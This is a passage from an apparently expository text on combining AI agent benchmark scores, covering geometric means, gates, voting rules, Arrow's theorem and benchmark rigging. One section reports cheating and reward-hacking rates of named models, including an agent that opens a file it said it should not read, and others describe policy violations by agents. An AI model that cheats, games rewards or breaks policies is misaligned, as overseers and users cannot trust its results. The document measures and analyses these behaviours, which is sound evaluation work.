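| gpt-4 | 4.01 | 43.8 |
| claude-2 | 2.49 | 0 |
| claude | 2.44 | 26.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.32 | 26.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.71 | 17.2 |
| claude-instant | 1.60 | 15.1 |
| chat-bison-001 | 1.39 | 16.0 |
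| text-davinci-002 | 1.25 | 11.3 |

claude and gpt-3.5-turbo tie, and claude-2 drops from second place to last because of its 0.0 in Web Browsing. Fourteen of the 19 open models also have at least one zero. More than half of the full table would therefore share last place, with claude-2 level with oasst-12b, whose published score is 0.03.

This effect of a zero would be justified if every job involved web browsing, but in AgentBench not every job does. A zero also doesn't prove that an agent has no ability. An agent that can do 2 per cent of some kind of task has a 36 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 such tasks. The predecessor of claude-2 scored 25.0 in Web Browsing, so it is hard to believe that claude-2 had no ability there.

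Leaving the zero out is worse, because an agent can then get a higher overall score by failing a task completely than by doing decently on it. The geometric mean of claude-2's other seven scores is 31.6. If it had matched its predecessor's 25.0 in Web Browsing, its mean across all eight tasks would have been only 30.7.

Another fix is to set a floor, a small value that replaces any score below it. With a floor of 0.1, claude-2 gets 15.4 and comes sixth of the eight. A floor of 1 gives it 20.5 and fourth place, and any floor above about 7.1 puts it second. There is no reason in the data to choose one of these floors over another.

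The last common repair is to add a constant to every score before multiplying and subtract it again at the end.

| Constant added | claude | gpt-3.5-turbo | claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.5 | 26.4 | 20.3 |
| 20 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 28.1 |
| 100 | 31.1 | 29.1 | 31.4 |

As the constant grows, the results approach the arithmetic means, and claude-2 moves from last of the three models to first. Adding a constant also makes the results depend on units again, which the geometric mean was supposed to prevent. Adding 1 to scores written as fractions has the same effect as adding 100 to percentages, so two people who both "add 1" to the same results can disagree about which model is best if one uses fractions and the other uses percentages.

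For success rates, a more principled version adds half a success and half a failure to each agent's count. Zero out of 50 becomes 1.0 per cent, but zero out of 20 becomes 2.4 per cent, so an agent that fails every attempt scores higher on a short test than on a long one. The method also doesn't apply to rewards and F1 scores. The geometric mean is best kept for tables without zeros, or for cases where a zero on one task should make the overall score zero.

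### Gates

A benchmark builder can make one kind of failure decisive by adding a gate, a condition that an agent must meet to get any credit. Artificial Analysis does this in AutomationBench-AA, its test of routine work across business software. Each task has objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and which the agent must not break. A program checks both in the final state of the simulated apps. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores 0 for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it met. For example, an agent that meets three of four objectives without breaking a guardrail scores 0.75, but one that meets all four and breaks a guardrail scores 0.

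This gate applies only within a task. Artificial Analysis averages the task scores and gives the result a 5 per cent weight in its Intelligence Index. An otherwise perfect agent that breaks a guardrail in one task out of five loses 20 points on the test and one point on the index. Scoring seven points higher on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 would offset that loss on the index.

Artificial Analysis also uses both approaches to penalize hallucination. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal drafting, any material hallucination (an invented fact or source that matters) reduces the task's score to zero. In AA-Omniscience, the factual quiz, accuracy has twice the weight of avoiding hallucination, so a model that gains five points of accuracy can invent answers at a rate ten points higher without lowering its score. This is defensible because one bad quiz answer does not invalidate the others.

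Benchmarks of office work can penalise failure far less heavily. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 tasks taken from real user sessions. A checklist counts for 30 per cent of the score, and a language model's judgement of quality counts for 70 per cent. The checklist can include whether protected files are intact. On a task with six checks, an agent that damages a protected file but does everything else perfectly loses only five points out of 100.

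### Averaging success with safety

A hypothetical agent completes 90 per cent of its tasks and breaks a rule in 20 per cent of them. Averaging its success rate of 90 with its safety rate of 80 gives 85, which looks respectable. An agent that does nothing would score 50 by the same formula, because it completes no tasks but never breaks a rule.

A gate gives the idle agent zero. What it gives the first agent depends on where the violations fell:

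| Violations | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| All in tasks the agent completed | 70% |
| Independent of success | 72% |
| As many as possible in tasks it failed | 80% |

The two averages are the same in all three cases, so they are not enough to calculate the gated score. The evaluator has to record both success and violations for each task.

The gate can also be too lenient, because it scores a task completed by breaking a rule the same as an ordinary failure. In the first case, the agent therefore ties with one that completes 70 per cent of its tasks and never breaks a rule, although most employers would prefer the agent that follows the rules. Where a violation can do real damage, the builder needs either a penalty that takes the score below zero or a maximum violation rate for the agent as a whole, similar to the hard constraint that Rabanser and colleagues use for safety.

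*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference a gate makes in practice. Its 375 tasks come from three business web applications and carry 3,057 policies, such as never deleting records. Its "completion under policy" score credits a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking any policy. Three agents completed 24.3 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 15.0 per cent under policy, so about 38 per cent of completions broke a policy.

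Completion under policy was 18.2 per cent on tasks with one policy and 7.1 per cent on tasks with five or more. Tasks with many policies may be harder, but a gate also becomes harder to pass with each rule it includes. An agent with an independent 3 per cent chance of breaking each rule will follow a single rule 97 per cent of the time and all of eight rules, about the average here, 78 per cent of the time. Two gated scores are therefore comparable only if the same rules apply to both.

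The gate also penalizes every rule violation equally. Levy and colleagues rank company policies above users' preferences, yet an agent gets zero whether it deletes a record or submits a form without asking first. They separately report a risk ratio for each type of policy, the number of violations divided by the number of policies of that type, which shows which kind of rule an agent tends to break.

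### One rate for misconduct

Some tests leave success out and report only how often an agent misbehaves. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good result without doing the task. Over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

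Even the best of these rates is high enough to matter. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sets the target rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that meets 100 opportunities has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once, assuming that the opportunities are independent and as tempting as those in the test.

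Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, publish the results by category behind a similar figure. They give agents difficult work, make it clear that they expect it to be honest, and plant an opportunity to cheat, such as a file with the answer. The overall rate is the plain average of ten categories, and it hides a good deal:

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Drawing competition | Simple computation | Client deliverables |
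|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 90% | 43% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest overall cheating rate of the nine agents tested, but only because clean results in five other categories offset its record in mathematical research, where it tried to cheat more often than not. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same overall rate but very different patterns of cheating across categories. The geometric mean would be a very poor choice here because a zero in any category makes the overall rate zero, which is the best possible score for misconduct. Five of the nine agents would receive that score. When higher scores are better, the minimum shows an agent's worst result. The equivalent for cheating is the highest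 rate in any category, which is 62 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and at least 82 per cent for every other agent.

The average also mixes units. Most categories count the episodes in which the agent tried to cheat. The software engineering category counts the tasks with cheating in any recorded attempt, and the sycophancy category measures how far an agent's estimates shift towards the user's views, which is not a rate.

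### What such a rate says about intent

An agent has aligned intent if it is trying to do what its user wants. A cheating rate comes closer to measuring this than a success rate does, because it measures what an agent does when doing the task properly and getting a good result require different actions. High cheating rates are more informative than low ones. In one run that Phan and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened the file in its next step, which would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task.

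Some high cheating rates are harder to interpret. In another test, cheating fell sharply when the researchers changed one sentence of the chess prompt to ask for a show of chess ability against other players instead of a win against the best chess algorithms. Some of the agents may have read the original wording as permission to use a chess engine.

Low rates are even harder to interpret. The overall cheating rate is roughly the chance that an agent finds an opportunity to cheat multiplied by the chance that it then takes it, and finding one depends on skill. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than current models, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. They also acted on a smaller share of the clues they found, so lower skill explains only part of the difference. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not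 take the opportunities they had planted.

A model's rate also depends on the scaffold. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6 per cent over nine categories in its developer's own scaffold and 96.6 per cent in a general-purpose one. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* still calls Claude Opus 5.5 the most trustworthy model, based on its rate of 11 per cent.

Trustworthiness also covers more than cheating. iAfrica reports that two Google models did best on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking. Forms of cheating also differ in seriousness. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents shortcuts that range from skipping a verification step to tampering with the functions that grade the work. A rate that counted these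 equally would be a poor measure of how much harm an agent might do.

### Success and cost

The Open Agent Leaderboard, a public benchmark for complete agent systems, reports quality and cost side by side. One good reason to report cost for whole systems is that the scaffold affects how much text the model processes. In *DuMateBench*, the model GLM-5.2 used 4.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task in the Claude Code scaffold and 0.9 million in OpenClaw. It also scored higher in OpenClaw, 72.5 against 66.7 out of 100.

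Usually the better system costs more, and someone has to decide how much the improvement is worth. A formula that puts everything on one scale could be

utility per task = v × p − c − h × r

Here p is the success rate, v the value of a completed task, c the cost of an attempt, r the rate of violations and h the average harm from a violation. The invented agent that completes 90 per cent of tasks and breaks a rule in 20 per cent can be compared with the careful one that completes 70 per cent and breaks no rules. If they cost the same, the first is better only when h is smaller than v, meaning that an average violation does less harm than a completed task does good. A gate on each task sets h equal to v whenever the violations fall in completed tasks, though few people who use a gate will have chosen that value deliberately.

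The formula assumes that every completed task is worth the same and that a failed attempt does no harm beyond the money spent on it. It also assumes that harm can be stated in money and added up, so one catastrophe counts the same as a thousand small breaches with the same total cost. Prices also change, so a ranking that depends on c can go out of date even if no agent gets better or worse.

Time raises the same difficulty. The agent DuMate with the model Opus 4.8 has the highest score in *DuMateBench*, 85.5, but took 1,039 seconds per task. The fastest combination, Claude Code with GPT-5.5, scored 78.3 in 275 seconds. If value rises in proportion to the score, the slower system is worth using only when a perfect result is worth more than about three hours of waiting. A financial report might be worth that much, but a quick edit might not. Niu and colleagues report time and tokens separately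 from the score. By their figures, six of the 20 combinations have no rival that is both faster and higher-scoring.

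## Ranking by votes instead of averaging scores

A formula that adds up success, harm and cost needs an exchange rate between them, and so does any average over unlike environments. Voting rules avoid this by treating each environment as a voter and each agent as a candidate. Each ballot ranks the agents by their scores in one environment, and the rule combines the ballots into an overall ranking. The ballots record the order of the agents but not the gaps between their scores, so the scores don't need to be normalised, and changing their units has no effect as long as better scores stay better.

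### Counting places

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, gives an agent one point for each rival it beats in an environment and half a point for each tie, then adds up the points across all environments. With eight agents, an agent gets seven points for finishing first in an environment and none for finishing last.

Mean win rate is the share of other agents that an agent beats, averaged over environments. It equals the agent's Borda points divided by the highest possible total, so the two rules produce the same ranking if they treat ties alike. Leaderboards tend to use mean win rate because a percentage is easier to read.

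The results for the eight commercial models are calculated from the scores in *AgentBench*. The rank sum adds up a model's places in the eight environments, so a lower sum is better.

| Model | Rank sum | Borda points (maximum 56) | Mean win rate | Place under AgentBench's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 12 | 52 | 92.9% | 1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 28.5 | 35.5 | 63.4% | 4 |
| claude-2 | 30 | 34 | 60.7% | 2 |
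| claude | 34.5 | 29.5 | 52.7% | 3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 39 | 25 | 44.6% | 5 |
| chat-bison-001 | 46.5 | 17.5 | 31.3% | 7 |
| claude-instant | 47 | 17 | 30.4% | 6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 50.5 | 13.5 | 24.1% | 8 |

gpt-3.5-turbo rises from fourth place to second. It comes first in the Database and Web Shopping environments and second in the Operating System, and its bad result in the household tasks costs it no more than any other shared last place would. claude-instant loses the advantage that the heavily weighted puzzles gave it, and falls just behind chat-bison.

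### Head-to-head contests

Pairwise majority compares two agents at a time. Agent A beats agent B if A scores higher in more environments than B does. The five leading models have these records against each other, with the wins of the model in the row listed first:

| | gpt-4 | gpt-3.5-turbo | claude-2 | claude | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | – | 6–2 | 7–1 | 8–0 | 7–1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2–6 | – | 5–3 | 4–4 | 5–3 |
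| claude-2 | 1–7 | 3–5 | – | 6–2 | 5–3 |
| claude | 0–8 | 4–4 | 2–6 | – | 5–3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1–7 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 | – |

gpt-4 beats every other model, including the three outside this table, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Below it the results don't quite form a ranking. gpt-3.5-turbo beats claude-2 and claude-2 beats claude, so gpt-3.5-turbo ought to beat claude, but those two tie.

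Voting can also produce a cycle, which is worse than a tie. If B's card-game score fell below A's in the first section's invented example, the database would rank the agents A, B, C, the web shop would rank them B, C, A, and the card game would rank them C, A, B. A would then beat B in two of the three environments, B would beat C in two, and C would beat A in two. Each environment's ranking is consistent, but the majority results leave no agent in first place. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

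Kemeny ranking avoids this by counting, for every possible ranking, how often an environment puts two agents in the opposite order, and choosing the ranking with the lowest count. The eight AgentBench ballots contain 222 pairwise comparisons of commercial models, excluding two ties. AgentBench's published order contradicts 57 of them. The Borda order contradicts 53, which is the minimum, though swapping its bottom two models also gives 53.

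Eight agents can be ranked in only 40,320 ways, but 27 can be ranked in more than 10^28. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to be fast on every large table. For this reason, *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) does not include Kemeny ranking among its eight voting rules for benchmarks.

### When other agents join

When gpt-3.5-turbo, claude-2 and claude are ranked only against each other, their rank sums are 15, 15 and 18, so the first two tie. In the full table of eight models, results against the other models break the tie. gpt-3.5-turbo beats gpt-4 in two environments and claude-2 beats gpt-4 in one, which puts gpt-3.5-turbo one point ahead. It gains another half point from text-davinci-002, which ties with gpt-3.5-turbo in the household tasks but beats claude-2 in two environments.

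Adding AgentBench's 19 open models does more than break a tie:

| Model | Mean win rate among 8 | Place | Mean win rate among 27 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 92.9% | 1 | 98.1% | 1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 63.4% | 2 | 89.9% | 2 |
| claude-2 | 60.7% | 3 | 80.3% | 5 |
| claude | 52.7% | 4 | 84.4% | 3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.6% | 5 | 82.2% | 4 |

claude-2 drops from third place to fifth, behind two models that it beats head to head. The cause is its 0.0 in Web Browsing. Among eight models, last place there costs it seven points. Among 27 it costs 26, because every open model scored something. None of the open models is a serious rival, since claude-2 beats each of them in the other seven environments. The order of good models again depends on how many weak ones the team tested, as it did with AgentBench's weights.

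The new order has some merit, though, because the open models add information that the eight ballots lacked. Among the commercial models, claude-2's score of zero ranked one place below claude-instant's 4.0. With 27 models, 19 more agents fall between claude-2 and its predecessor, claude, which scored 25.0, so the ranks begin to reflect the size of the gap. A Borda count over many agents roughly measures the margin between two scores by counting the agents between them, but that count depends on which agents are included.

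A developer could exploit that. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Call the models K, L and M. Four tasks rank them K, L, M, three rank them L, M, K, and two rank them M, K, L. K and L have ten wins each and M has seven. A fourth model then joins, placed directly below L in every task. L beats the newcomer nine times and K beats it six times, so L now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for K, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

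Zhang and Hardt use the example to show that adding a new model can reorder the old ones. L's developer could create a model that always finishes just behind L by submitting a slightly worse version of L. On a leaderboard that accepts open submissions and ranks by mean win rate, developers can therefore raise their own agent's rank by uploading weaker copies of it. Under pairwise majority, the copies would not affect the comparison between K and L, which involves only those two models.

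### Arrow's theorem in benchmark terms

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable when the only inputs are rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the five conditions in their modern form. With environments for voters and agents for candidates, they become:

| Condition | What it requires of a benchmark |
|---|---|
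| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever order each environment puts the agents in. |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking from best to worst. It may contain ties but no cycles. |
| Weak Pareto | If A beats B in every environment, A ranks above B overall. |
| Non-dictatorship | No environment always gets its way whenever it places one agent above another. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of A and B depends only on how each environment orders A and B. |

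Under the theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more agents. Pairwise majority fails social ordering because it can produce cycles. Borda, mean win rate and Kemeny ranking always produce a ranking, but they fail independence. Ranking the agents by the database environment alone would meet every condition except non-dictatorship.

Arrow's independence condition differs slightly from the failures described above. It concerns changes in a third agent's results while the list of agents stays fixed. On leaderboards, people more often notice the problem when a third agent is added or removed. Arrow illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, but later writers thought this example belonged to a different condition. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for lists of models that can change, which is the form that matters for a live leaderboard.

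Independence is also the condition that critics have attacked most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gerry Mackie's objection that "irrelevant" has two meanings. Voters' views on Abraham Lincoln clearly shouldn't affect a comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore in 2000, but the condition also rules out using their views on Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. In AgentBench, the open models are more like Nader, because they ran the same tasks and their scores show how unusual a zero in Web Browsing was. A builder may reasonably decide that this information should count, but it is hard to defend letting it count in proportion to the number of models that happened to be available.

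Under the theorem, no rule can avoid both cycles and reversals for every possible table of results while also satisfying the other conditions. A particular table may still produce neither. The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because Arrow allowed only rankings as input. He thought that strengths of preference could not be compared between people, so there was no way to tell how strongly one person must want something to outweigh another's opposition.

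Amartya Sen extended the framework to include numerical measures of how well off people are, so that one could study what follows if those measures can be meaningfully compared between people. A plain average of success rates makes the same kind of comparison between environments. It ranks agents from best to worst and places one agent above another if it scores higher in every environment. No single environment determines the ranking as long as the scales are similar, and the order of two agents depends only on their own scores.

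Averaging scores requires a reason why ten points lost in one environment and ten gained in another cancel out. This is easier to justify for success rates than for people's preferences, since a firm can say what a finished task is worth to it. But if the builder uses other agents' results to put the scores on a common scale, those agents again affect how any two agents compare.

### How often rankings change in practice

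Rofin and colleagues measured how often independence fails on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already ranked, averaging over 50 runs. On GLUE, which had 30 systems, the order changed 8.0 times under Borda and 2.8 times under Copeland's rule, which scores each system by the number of others it beats in pairwise majority votes minus the number it loses to. On SuperGLUE, the figures were 5.4 and 0.9. Under the plain average, the order never changed, as the theory predicts.

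Copeland's rule looks like a good compromise for AgentBench too. Calculated from the published scores, it ranks the eight commercial models in the same order as Borda. Adding the 19 open models doesn't change the first five places, because each of those five models beats every open model. The drawback is that the rule produces more ties, with six tied alternatives on GLUE compared with none under Borda.

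The same study shows that rankings can depend heavily on the voting rule. The human baseline on GLUE rose 13 places, to second, when the researchers replaced the plain average with plurality, which counts only first places. Humans were the best at several tasks and mediocre at others. But plurality is a poor way to rank a whole field. In AgentBench, it would give gpt-4 six votes, gpt-3.5-turbo two, and every other model none.

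Voting doesn't remove the need to choose weights. Giving each environment one vote is itself a weighting, and two near-identical environments get two votes. Rofin and colleagues check whether any set of task weights would make a particular system the Condorcet winner, given the results. On SuperGLUE, such weights exist for 10 of the 22 systems, while the other 12 can't win however the tasks are weighted.

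### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

If every environment in a benchmark ranked the agents the same way, these problems would never arise, but there would also be no reason to have more than one environment. Zhang and Hardt studied how diversity and stability are related in 18 existing benchmarks.

Their measure of diversity is one minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look unrelated. For AgentBench's eight commercial models, the rank sums above give 0.58.

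The researchers measured instability by searching for the harmless-looking change that would disturb the ranking most. For the 11 benchmarks that use mean win rate, they took the top fifth of the models and looked for the set of lower-ranked models that would reorder them most when added. In more than half of these benchmarks, some model could move by at least half the length of the list.

For the seven benchmarks that average scores, the harmless change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Under the paper's formula, this shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. By choosing how much noise to add to each task, the search could reverse the overall order of 54 per cent of all pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, and 11 per cent on GLUE, which had a diversity of 0.16.

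More diverse benchmarks were less stable in both groups. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for the averaging benchmarks and 0.61 for the win-rate benchmarks, where missing results made diversity harder to estimate. Zhang and Hardt conclude that existing benchmarks trade stability for diversity.

The size of the instability deserves some scepticism. Shrinking the gaps on a task has the same effect as lowering its weight, and the search could destroy 99 per cent or more of a task's answers, so one task could count at least a hundred times as much as another. Large changes in the ranking are unsurprising when the weights are that unequal. Zhang and Hardt also tried a milder version that kept at least half of every task's answers, so that no weight could more than double relative to another. It still reversed 13 per cent of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard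 and moved one model by 45 per cent of the list. This result is more worrying because people who build benchmarks do disagree about weights by a factor of two.

The basic trade-off is still convincing. If two agents rank in a different order in different environments, their overall order has to depend on how much each environment counts or on which other agents are present. Adding a more varied environment makes a benchmark cover more, but it usually makes the order of close competitors less certain.

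### When majorities agree with themselves

Voters can also stand for different measures of the same task. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and let accuracy, running time and length of output vote on the models. These are the results for three models on the formal logic questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds | Output length (bytes) |
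|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Cycles like this occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects.

They also tested mean win rate, in the form of average ranks. In each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models on the same three measures, then added a sixteenth model. This changed the order of at least two of the original models in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than the other 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. As a result, Claude 3 Opus dropped one place on speed and fell from third to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

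Both counts record only whether any problem can be found. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of the models formed a cycle on any three of six measures. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.7 per cent of a much larger set of specified comparisons, which covered three to nine models and three to six measures. The figure for random rankings of the same sizes was 66.6 per cent.

Gordienko and colleagues then ask what prevents cycles in a majority vote. Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible set of ballots, but real ballots may follow a pattern that excludes the sets that produce cycles. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness, in which the agents can be arranged in one line so that each voter has a favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if ballots are single-peaked and the number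 of voters is odd, pairwise majority always yields a consistent ranking.

On questions about human ageing, for example, the newer of two GPT-4 versions was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 was never last on any measure, so it can be placed in the middle of the line, and it beats each of the others on two measures out of three. Voting can pick a compromise like this without anyone having to decide how many percentage points of accuracy a second is worth.

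AgentBench nearly satisfies the condition for gpt-3.5-turbo, claude-2 and claude. If claude-2 is placed in the middle, seven of the eight ballots fit. The exception is Web Browsing, where claude-2 came last. Without that environment, the number of voters is odd and the tie disappears. gpt-3.5-turbo then beats both of the others 4–3, and claude-2 beats claude 6–1. One unusual result was enough to spoil the ranking, though this doesn't justify dropping Web Browsing.

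Two other patterns also work. One is group-separability, where any set of agents can be split into two groups so that every voter ranks one whole group above the other, though voters may differ on which. Like single-peakedness, it needs an odd number of voters. The other is near-consensus, where any two voters disagree about at most one pair of agents.

These patterns were common when the voters measured nearly the same thing. With three measures of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they treated the format of an answer, the ballots were single-peaked 99.98 per cent of the time. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure fell to 39.8 per cent. Larger sets of models also fit the pattern less often. No dataset was single-peaked in OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets where the voters were accuracy and two kinds of running time.

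Voting can still give a useful result when a dataset fails the test. On 40 of those 80 datasets, the majority results formed a consistent ranking, and on another 21, one method beat all the others even though the rest of the ranking contained a conflict. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking first for a consistent ranking and then for an overall winner. If there is no overall winner, they suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats every agent outside it. On 18 of the remaining 19 datasets, this group was smaller than the full list. Someone choosing an agent may find a shortlist of three more useful than a ranking that depends on how its builder broke a cycle.

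It is unclear how far this carries over to agents. Models often trade accuracy against speed because of their size, so they naturally fall in order from fastest to most accurate. Agent tasks such as web shopping, card games and database work have no obvious order like this, so a builder would have to test for the pattern in the results rather than assume it.

### How many tasks it takes to cheat

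Developers can raise a model's score by training it on a benchmark's own questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat this as bribing voters. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to bring it to first place. They assumed that training gives a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else.

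| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard: median number of tasks, of 24 | MMLU: median number of subjects, of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |

The study used the results of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. A typical developer would have to cheat on nearly all of the tasks to win under mean win rate, and on about half of them to win under the other rules.

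Ranking by votes limits what one environment can contribute, since first place is worth the same whether the agent scores 35 or 100. AgentBench's published scores show the effect. Suppose claude-2's developer wants to overtake gpt-4 and can train the model to a perfect score in any environment. Under AgentBench's own rule, a perfect score on the puzzles alone would raise claude-2 from 2.49 to about 5.8, well above gpt-4's 4.01. Under a plain average, claude-2 would need perfect scores in two environments, for example the puzzles and Web Browsing. Under mean win rate among the eight commercial models, it would need four.

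Mean win rate gives less protection against models already near the top, where it matters most, because they need little improvement to reach first place under either mean win rate or the arithmetic mean. The medians describe typical models, many of them far from the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1 per cent of models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the arithmetic mean, compared with 0.5 per cent under mean win rate.

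The researchers also prove that finding the set of tasks that requires the least effort is NP-hard under mean win rate. This offers little protection in practice, since they solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with standard software. Their model also leaves out the trick of submitting weaker copies of one's own agent, which works against mean win rate but not against an average. The trick is a plausible concern because the same BIG-Bench Hard table includes many closely related variants uploaded by the same developers.

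HELM, the evaluation project that supplied the MMLU results for both studies, has used both voting and averaging. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it first used mean win rate because its tests had different metrics that could not sensibly be averaged. In 2025 a newer version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score because win rates depended on which models were compared and changed a lot with small differences in score.

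All these figures for rigging come from suites of questions with short answers. An agent benchmark usually has far fewer environments, often between five and ten, so a developer has fewer to rig under any rule. But training an agent to a perfect score in a working web shop may be much harder than having a model memorise answers. The order of the rules by how hard they are to rig probably carries over to agent benchmarks, since it follows from how the rules work, but the number of tasks a developer would have to rig doesn't.

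### What the margins are worth

A vote ignores how large each win is, which can change the ranking. gpt-3.5-turbo beats claude-2 in five environments, by 20.0, 14.5, 9.4, 2.7 and 2.1 points, and loses in three, by 38.0, 21.8 and 15.4 points. gpt-3.5-turbo therefore wins the vote, but claude-2 has the higher plain average, 33.3 to 29.9. A user with equal numbers of all eight kinds of task would lose useful information by counting wins, at least if points mean similar things across environments.

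Two of gpt-3.5-turbo's five wins are also very small. Its lead in the puzzles is 2.1 points, or about one puzzle out of 50, and its lead in Web Shopping is 2.7 points of average reward. Either could easily be luck. A vote counts a chance difference of two points as a full win, whereas an average counts it as only two points. If differences of less than three points counted as ties, the vote would end 3–3. Gordienko and colleagues did something similar in their search for cycles, leaving out a measure's vote when two models' scores on it were almost equal. A benchmark that uses votes should always allow for such near-ties, with the threshold set by the noise in each environment.

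Voting is less sensitive to bad scales and extreme scores than averaging. Benchmark builders don't have to decide how many fish in one task are worth a database query in another, and a huge score in one game can't outweigh all the other results. A zero at worst puts an agent last on that task, whereas under a geometric mean it makes the agent's overall score zero. These are strong reasons to use voting for a table that mixes success rates with Elo ratings, prediction errors and running times.

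Averaging is better than voting for a table of success rates on tasks of comparable value. The margins between agents measure tasks completed, which is what most users want to know, and an average uses those margins without letting other agents affect the order of any two. Where a vote is the better choice, pairwise majority or Copeland's rule is usually safer than mean win rate on a leaderboard that anyone can enter. Mean win rate makes more sense for a finished study with a fixed list of agents, because it uses the extra information in the ranks and nobody can add a clone to change the ranking.

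## Comparing agents that have not run the same tasks

The averaging and voting rules in the earlier sections assume a complete score table, but most tables of agent results have gaps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is better organised than most, but it has gaps too. Hardy and colleagues analysed HAL data covering 54 models and nine benchmarks. Only 182 of the 486 possible model-benchmark pairs had results, and only nine models had run on every benchmark.

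One reason agents haven't all run the same tasks is cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on HAL's first 21,730 runs. The only model they didn't run on every benchmark was Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $75 per million output tokens, compared with $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Software can also prevent runs. Several scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for two models. Most scaffolds fit only one benchmark, and 11 of the 13 in HAL's data ran on just one. Kapoor and colleagues also threw out one scaffold's results after discovering that test data had leaked into it. Finally, nobody can run a retired model on a task written after its retirement.

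### The better agent with the lower average

The simplest response is to average each agent over whatever it ran. Suppose agent U ran an email test and a web-browsing test, while agent V ran the web-browsing test and a harder coding test. These are their invented success rates:

| Agent | Email (%) | Web browsing (%) | Coding (%) | Average of tests run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 90 | 60 | – | 75 |
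| V | – | 80 | 40 | 60 |

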